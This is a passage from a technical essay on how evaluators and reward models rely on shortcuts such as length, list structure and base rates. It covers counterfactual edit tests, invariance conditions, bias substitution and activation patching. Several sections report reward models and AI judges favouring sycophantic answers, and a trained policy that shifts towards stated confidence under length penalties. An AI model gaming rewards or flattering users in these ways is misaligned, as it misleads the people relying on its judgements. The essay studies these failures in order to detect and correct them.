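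*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this situation underspecification and finds it in every application it examines. Choices that developers make for convenience, such as the random starting weights, can change how a model behaves under a shift without changing its ordinary test scores. According to the paper, a useful sign of underspecification is that some models get much worse under a shift while others with similar ordinary test scores don't. If the shift only made the task harder, they would all get worse.

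Gerigk and colleagues found that their robots' use of shortcuts varied both with the underlying model and between training runs. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 learned from the same demonstrations and differ only in the vision-language model they are built on, yet their shortcut rates on the cube task were 0% and 100%. On another task, they trained a policy called π0.5 three times with scrubbing. The shortcut disappeared in two runs, but the shortcut rate stayed at about 90% in the third. A single training run can therefore be weak evidence about the training method, so a tester who wants to judge the method has to repeat the run several times.

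Reward models can have the same problem. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models that output a score directly with "implicit" ones, whose score comes from the probabilities a language model gives to an answer. In a simplified setting, it proves that training brings both kinds to perfect accuracy on the training pairs, so that accuracy can't show which kind will judge new answers better.

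An evaluator that passes a test under one shift may fail under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested this for language models by comparing their scores on several shifted test sets for the same task. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so the analysis first removed the part of each score that performance on familiar data could predict. The remaining differences showed no clear pattern across test sets. V0's score of 0.7 on held-out mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence about how well it would rank problems in law or programming, even for a familiar policy.

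## Does using the query amount to causal reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues call I(Y; X | C), the information that the query adds about the outcome once the context is known, "causal reasoning", although an appendix labels it "instance reasoning". This quantity can't show what causes what. It depends only on how often queries, contexts and outcomes occur together, and within a context, the query contains as much information about the outcome as the outcome does about the query.

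The phrase "causal reasoning" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The query helps to predict the outcome for someone who already knows the context | Past queries, contexts and outcomes |
| Cause of the outcome | Changing some feature of the query would change the chance of success | New attempts at edited queries |
| Cause of the score | The evaluator's processing of that feature produces its score | Scores for edited queries, or changes made inside the evaluator |

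*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) explains the difference with computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates association from intervention and from reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. I(Y; X | C) measures association, which can exist without a causal effect. For example, countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates, but national wealth could explain both. If so, chocolate consumption would predict prizes even though handing out chocolate would not produce any.

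### An evaluator that only measures length

In a version of the earlier example with the weak system W and the strong system S, every geometry problem is long because it describes a figure in words, and every algebra problem is short. An evaluator identifies the system from the context and then measures only the length of the problem. For W, it outputs 0.4 for short problems and 0 for long ones. For S, it outputs 0.7 for short problems and 0.9 for long ones.

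These outputs are the same as those of the full conditional, so the evaluator captures all 0.142 bits of I(Y; X | C), has the best possible within-context AUC and gets every reversal pair right. Testing it on new problems from the same source won't show that it relies on length either. Even if only nine in ten problems of each type had the usual length, length would still provide 0.079 of the 0.142 bits.

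Length predicts the outcome here and produces the evaluator's score, but it doesn't affect the outcome, since adding words to an algebra problem wouldn't make W fail. The type of problem does affect whether W succeeds, but the evaluator never processes it.

Zhang and colleagues also call the information about the context a shortcut, which is misleading. The choice of system is a cause of the outcome, since giving an algebra problem to S instead of W raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7. However, the record that V0 receives does not itself affect the outcome. Changing failures to successes in the record would probably make V0 predict more successes, but it would not make the system any better at solving problems.

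Both of V0's uses require only good predictions. A rule based on length would allocate attempts as well as one based on problem type, as long as length and type stayed linked. Zhang and colleagues use "causal" mainly to contrast V0 with an evaluator that has learned only base rates, and V0's held-out results support that contrast. They also argue that V0 can use a policy's failures at geometry to predict how it will do on a geometry problem unlike any in the record. A baseline that averages the results of similar past problems can't do that, and its within-context AUC in the standard test was between 0.75 and 0.86, lower than V0's.

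That comparison still concerns prediction. The causal claims matter when the link between features changes. For example, if a new collection states its geometry problems briefly, the length rule would fail. V0's results on other problem sets show that its ranking held up under some shifts, but they don't show which features it relied on.

### Editing one feature at a time

Swapping the whole query changes every feature at once, so it can't show which one mattered. A more precise test edits a single feature and holds the rest fixed. With a value model, the tester can give the edited problem to both the system and the evaluator. For W, the results would be as follows.

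| Problem given to W | W's true chance of success | Evaluator that uses type | Evaluator that uses length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short algebra problem | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same problem with irrelevant words added | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Short geometry problem | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The column of true chances shows what causes W's success, and the evaluators' columns show what causes their scores. The tester needs both because real systems may do worse on long texts, and an evaluator that lowered its score for the added words would then be right.

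With reward models, human judgements take the place of new attempts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair of answers. They then tested four reward models trained on the same preference data, and three now-old general-purpose language models acting as judges.

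The study measured how often a model preferred the answer with the stronger feature (skew) and how often its choice differed from the human majority (miscalibration). The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon.

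A large skew isn't necessarily a fault. The reward models' miscalibration was lowest for structure, at about 15%, because people preferred lists too. The AI judges' behaviour on sycophancy is more worrying because they chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. But miscalibration is hard to interpret when people are evenly divided. If chance decides which answer gets the majority, any evaluator will disagree with about half of the majorities, whether or not it is biased.

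Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the skew to the training data. When only one of two answers had list structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward models apparently turned modest patterns in the data into strong preferences.

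To correct this, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Results improved most for vagueness and jargon, but miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did.

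The design makes overcorrection likely. In the added pairs, the feature appears only in losing answers, so a reward model can learn to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. Similarly, the judge that Wang and colleagues trained only on false claims learned to oppose claims. With only 100 pairs per feature, though, changes of four or five points could also be due to chance.

### Pairs that should change the score and pairs that shouldn't

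In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a reward model with both kinds of pair. Their method, Crome, uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify which attributes matter for a good answer to each question, such as accuracy or conciseness. Gemini then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these attributes. The original and the rewrite form a causal pair, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

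To create a neutral pair, Srivastava and colleagues keep two answers, replace the question with an unrelated one, and label the pair a tie, much as Liu and colleagues do in RRM. This doesn't require listing superficial features in advance.

The following table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM. All three reward models started from the same 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
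|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety questions | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| reWordBench, which alters texts without changing their meaning | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| RewardBench pairs whose correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

RRM's 67.7% on the last row is far below its overall accuracy. We would expect this from a reward model that checks whether an answer is on topic and then prefers the longer one. Crome loses much less accuracy on these pairs, probably because it learns differences between two on-topic answers from its causal pairs. Crome's gains are less uniform elsewhere. In a version that scores each answer separately, it led RRM by only two points overall and was 3.3 points behind on difficult chat questions. On reWordBench, it improved on 21 of 23 alterations but did 31 points worse on one that appends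 code.

Crome's causal attributes are the ones Gemini labels as important. If Gemini is wrong about what makes an answer good, the reward model will learn the mistake. Accuracy fell when Srivastava and colleagues used superficial attributes such as emoji and length instead, so the choice of attributes matters. The trained reward models also scored 2.9 points higher on RewardBench than Gemini did, so they weren't simply copying its judgements.

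### Why edits change more than one feature

An edit usually changes more than the tester intended, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, Gemini expanded an answer about global warming while making it more accurate. A reward model trained on that pair could learn to reward accuracy, length or both.

In *RATE* (2024), Reber and colleagues propose a partial correction, which is to rewrite the rewritten text again. They illustrate it with whether a text starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the reward.

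| Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel: −7.6 | Doesn't: −5.6 | Starts with a vowel: −5.6 |
| Doesn't: −5.2 | Starts with a vowel: −5.2 | Doesn't: −5.1 |

The language model fixed typos in the top row's text while changing its opening. Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2. Comparing the two rewrites, which both lack the typos, gives a difference of 0. Averaged over the two rows, the simple comparison gives an effect of −1 and the corrected one −0.05. Two rounds of rewriting for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60. Reber and colleagues report that the correction changed the estimates substantially across a range of reward models, features and datasets.

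Rewriting twice cancels changes that the language model makes in both directions, such as correcting typos, but not changes that accompany the feature itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this correction, but the longer answer in their example about exercise adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that stress involves cortisol. If the language model removes these details when it shortens the answer again, the two rewrites still differ in content as well as length.

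Kim and colleagues sort responses into five length groups and use a classifier to check whether a rewrite has kept the meaning. To diagnose length bias, they create several versions of each response in a pair, with different lengths, and count how often the reward model reverses its preference. They flag the pair if more than half of the comparisons reverse, which means at least six of the ten comparisons when each response has five versions.

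A reversal shows that length affected the score, provided the meaning stayed the same, but it doesn't show which response is better. Kim and colleagues nevertheless relabel flagged pairs in favour of the response that scores higher after the lengths are matched. They assume that once two responses are equally long, the reward model's preference reflects the quality of their content, but it could also reflect tone or formatting.

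### Testing for invariance without edits

A predictor is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature, and whatever follows from it, would never change the prediction. Veitch and colleagues define the idea in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) and derive conditions that a tester can check in ordinary data, without editing the text. They warn that a method suited to one causal structure may fail in another, because the right condition depends on whether the text affects the outcome or the outcome affects the text.

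Suppose first that the text affects the outcome, as a problem affects whether a system solves it. One customer writes formally and another casually, and each sends equal numbers of algebra and geometry problems to the same system. The formal customer pays for more computing time, so the system solves 90% of that customer's algebra problems and 50% of the geometry problems, compared with 50% and 10% for the casual customer. Style itself has no effect. An evaluator that ignores style gives algebra problems a 0.7 probability of being solved and geometry problems 0.3.

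Now suppose the outcome affects the text, as when someone's occupation determines what their biography contains. Half the people are surgeons and half are nurses. Men make up 80% of the surgeons and 20% of the nurses. Biographies mention operations for 90% of surgeons and 10% of nurses, regardless of gender. An evaluator that ignores gender gives "surgeon" a probability of 0.9 if the biography mentions operations and 0.1 otherwise.

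Neither evaluator uses the irrelevant feature, but each one fails a test that suits the other.

| Setting | Average score over all cases | Average score among cases with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The text affects the outcome | Formal 0.50, casual 0.50 | Successes: formal 0.56, casual 0.63 |
| The outcome affects the text | Men 0.69, women 0.31 | Surgeons: men 0.82, women 0.82 |

In the first setting, a success on a casual problem is more likely to be on algebra, because the casual customer's geometry problems almost always fail. Comparing only successes therefore creates a link between style and score. In the second setting, more of the men are surgeons, so their average score should be higher. A tester who required men and women to have equal average scores would reject an evaluator that never uses gender.

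V0's problems exist before anyone attempts them, and reward models usually learn from answers that existed before people compared them. For both, the overall comparison within each context is usually the right one. SNLI is the reverse case, because its workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Even for an invariant evaluator, the overall averages could differ if the problems were filtered by both style and outcome. An evaluator could also pass the right comparison without being invariant, because its responses to style could cancel out on average.

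### Measuring the strength of a shortcut

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, measure how far an edit moves a prediction. They assume that the outcome affects the text, as in the biographies. They work with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because under their assumptions the shortcut adds a constant on that scale:

log-odds of the prediction = log-odds from the relevant content + λ(s),

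where s is the value of the shortcut feature and

λ(s) = ln[P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)].

In the biography example, with surgeons as Y = 1, λ is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 for men and −1.39 for women. If a biography mentions operations, a model that has learned these proportions gives a 97% chance that the person is a surgeon for a man and 69% for a woman. Changing only the names and pronouns shifts the log-odds by 2.77. Matton and colleagues measure the strength of the shortcut without labels, by averaging this shift over many texts and taking its absolute size.

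The paper also removes the shortcut without retraining, by averaging the model's predictions over the edited versions of each text. It proves that any fixed weights in this average give the same AUC as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut, although the resulting probabilities will generally be miscalibrated.

Both results require that the editor changes only the shortcut, that the list of shortcut values is known, and that the model has learned the training proportions exactly. For a value model, the shift may vary because the problem affects the outcome. In the running example, lengthening a problem lowers the length evaluator's score for W and raises it for S, so the tester should compute the strength separately for each system.

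### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers who find a shortcut usually try to remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for reward models used in reinforcement learning, test data alone may not reveal whether the removal worked. If the developer penalises length, for example, the policy may learn to score well in another way, such as by sounding confident.

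They classify a correction by what happens to the policy after training.

| True quality of the policy's answers | No other superficial feature shifts | Another superficial feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

Their theorem is that all four cases can look identical on the data used to audit the reward model. When they do, no score computed from those data, including accuracy and win rates, can distinguish them, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the data.

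The reason is that the result also depends on the policy before training. In the theory, training turns an initial policy π₀ into one whose probability for each answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where r is the reward and β controls how closely the policy must stay to where it began. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model gives the confident one 1 point more, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e², or about 7.4. A policy that began with confident answers half the time will give them 88% of the time. One that began at 1% will reach only 7%. The same reward model, with the same audit scores, has very different effects.

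The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. Its proof uses normally distributed features and varies only the initial policy. It assumes single-turn conversations and training that reaches the exact optimum given by the formula. A developer who knows which policy will be trained has more information than the theorem assumes.

The result doesn't apply to evidence from the trained policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a tester can distinguish the four cases by comparing a policy trained with the correction to one trained without it, measuring the change in true quality and the average change in every other superficial feature. They recommend short training runs, or selecting the best of several answers, with at least two different initial policies, while tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. In practice, the tester has to substitute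 something like factual accuracy for true quality, and the policy could still exploit a feature that isn't on the list. Averages can also miss a change in the spread of a feature. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reports all the evidence needed to show success.

In their experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and increasing penalties for length. The average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The penalty therefore did harm, but a shift towards confidence may not explain the lower accuracy, because pressure to write less could have made the answers worse directly.

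They also re-examined a published length correction that had seemed to work. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Pooling hid that, within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction.

The result applies less directly to a value model like V0, because the policy isn't trained to raise V0's predictions. But a developer who stops an evaluator from relying on base rates should still check what it relies on instead. Average difficulty is one likely substitute, since V0's ranking loss rewards using it.

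### Looking inside the evaluator

Edits show whether a feature affects the score, and studying a model's internals can show how. The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a feature of the input from the model's activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output). If a probe can identify the type of problem from an evaluator's activations, the activations contain that information, but the evaluator may not use it.

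A reward model's last step shows the difference. *reward-lens* (2026) describes this step as a weighted sum of the final activations plus a constant. Suppose there are two final activations, one that is 5 for long answers and 1 for short ones, and another that represents correctness. A probe can read length perfectly from the first activation, whatever its weight in the sum. If that weight is 0, the activation doesn't affect the score. If it is 0.5, a long answer scores 2 points higher than an equally correct short one.

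Researchers use activation patching, which replaces activations inside a model, to test whether information affects the score. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes three runs. The model processes one input, then a second that differs in some feature, and then the first again with one activation replaced by its value from the second run. With an evaluator, the inputs could be W's record with an algebra problem and the same record with a geometry problem. If replacing one activation lowers the score from 0.4 towards 0, that activation contributes to the difference between the two scores. To separate the effect of problem length from that of problem type, the tester would need two versions of one problem that differ only in length.

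*Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching results vary with how the second input differs and which output the researcher measures. An activation can also affect the output by passing on information that another part of the model computed. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that patching shows a causal contribution under particular conditions but does not fully explain a model's algorithm.

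Few studies of this kind have been done on reward models. *reward-lens* calls such work "almost non-existent" and provides software for it, including a form of patching. The paper initially applies the software to two reward models. No study of this kind seems to have been published on a value model like V0.

The most substantial evidence comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, who removed information from five reward models instead of replacing it. For length, they collected correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model write longer versions, which averaged 477 words compared with 171. They subtracted the average final activations for the short answers from those for the long ones. This gave a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents verbosity. They then replaced each final activation vector h with

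h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p.

If the reward is a weighted sum with weights w, removing the direction p from h changes the reward by −(p · h)(w · p). Removing a direction perpendicular to w therefore has no effect on the score, even if a probe reads that direction easily. Here, removing the direction did change the scores. It reduced an older reward model's preference for long answers and several newer models' penalty on them, without lowering accuracy on the short answers. On new prompts with 64 candidate answers each, the average correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 in absolute size. Lamparth and colleagues later found that the correction improved answers for four of the five reward models.

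The same technique reduced a bias against uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing directions for stated confidence had mixed results. The correlation between a reward model's preferred confidence level and whether it had picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The removed directions apparently contained useful information as well as bias.

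All five reward models showed sycophancy. In between 24% and 63% of cases, they favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, even though they picked the right answer without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues could not use the method to reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. They conclude that the activations for agreeing with the user overlap with those for useful signals. The sycophancy also shows that text in the prompt can make a reward model's scores worse, so a model that is sensitive to the query does not always judge well.

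Zhang and colleagues don't test what the adapter's features represent, but V0's design would make a similar experiment fairly easy. A tester could write a short and a long version of the same problem, then replace the short version's features with the long version's, a few at a time, while leaving the policy's record unchanged. A large change in the prediction would show that length affects it through those features. The tester would still have to let the policy attempt both versions to find out whether the effect is justified.
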